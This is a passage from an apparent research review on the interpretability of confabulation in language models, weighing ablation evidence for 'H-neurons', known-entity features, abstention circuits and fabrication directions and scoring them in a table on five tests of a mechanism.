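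This reply seems right about what a mechanism is, but it changes the claim from one about a particular set of neurons to one about a computation that various sets can perform. Researchers then have to specify the computation and show that different sets perform it. Bayat Makou and colleagues could do this because copying has an exact definition. The recognition account comes fairly close to an exact definition, since it specifies that a familiar name inhibits features that would otherwise make the model abstain. "Over-compliance" is much vaguer, so it would be hard to tell whether two groups of neurons both compute it.

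Researchers can also rely too readily on redundancy to explain null results. It may explain why Vaddi and Vaddi's ablations barely changed the rate of wrong answers, but the neurons they switched off may never have influenced the answer. Researchers could test these explanations by switching off the whole correlated group instead of a few members. If the neurons are redundant, false answers should become much less common, and switching off the same number of random neurons should not have that effect. If the neurons only predict errors without causing them, switching off the whole group should do little beyond damaging the model's general performance.

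Cavus and colleagues suggest a related experiment for future work, using unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the H-neurons as the control group. If changing those neurons affected the answers as much as changing the H-neurons did, and changing random neurons did not, the case for a shared mechanism would be much stronger. The mechanism would be specific to confabulation only if the intervention left most true answers unchanged, and a larger group of neurons is more likely to include some that the model needs to answer correctly.

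### How the candidates score on the five tests

The table applies the five tests given at the start to the main candidates. "Untested" means the studies of that candidate do not report the test. The abstention-opener feature, which promotes the token "As" in Qwen, marks abstention, so its first entry shows how well it separates abstentions from confabulations.

| Candidate | Predicts the behaviour | Changing it changes the behaviour | Specific to confabulation | Found again by another run or method | Holds on other data and models |
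|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity features (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Untested for confabulations; separates known from unknown names | Partly: clear in a few Haiku examples, weak in Gemma, no drop in abstention in Llama | No: also active before correct answers | Partly: similar features in several models, but with different influence | Partly: four kinds of entity; long answers untested |
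| H-neurons (six Mistral, Gemma and Llama models) | Partly: better than random neurons; comparison with wording untested | Weakly: small changes in compliance and accuracy | No: sycophancy and harmful replies change too | Partly: overlap of 0.45 to 0.69 between resamples, little overlap under L2 | Partly: prediction transfers, but most of the neurons differ |
| Commit-Abstain Circuit (ten models from five families) | Partly: unanswerable questions only; comparison with wording untested | Partly: moderate amplification works as expected, removal often does not | No: fewer wrong answers, but about as many new wrong abstentions | Partly: stable under changed settings; new samples of questions untested | Partly: similar pattern in ten models; wrong answers to answerable questions untested |
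| Fabrication directions (mainly Llama 3 models) | Partly: good on invented entities and in long texts; comparison with wording untested | Partly: fewer answers about invented entities | Untested for the truth of answers about real entities | Unclear: two ways of extracting a direction both work, perhaps along different lines | Partly: the celebrity direction transfers well, the medical one only in some models |
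| Abstention-opener feature (Qwen3-1.7B) | Weakly: active before every abstention, but also before 49% of confabulations | Partly: changes the opening of all 30 replies tested, but only about 30% become abstentions | Untested for this feature; strong pushes along the probe's direction cost correct answers | No: very different directions have the same effect | Untested: the feature comes from one model's dictionary |
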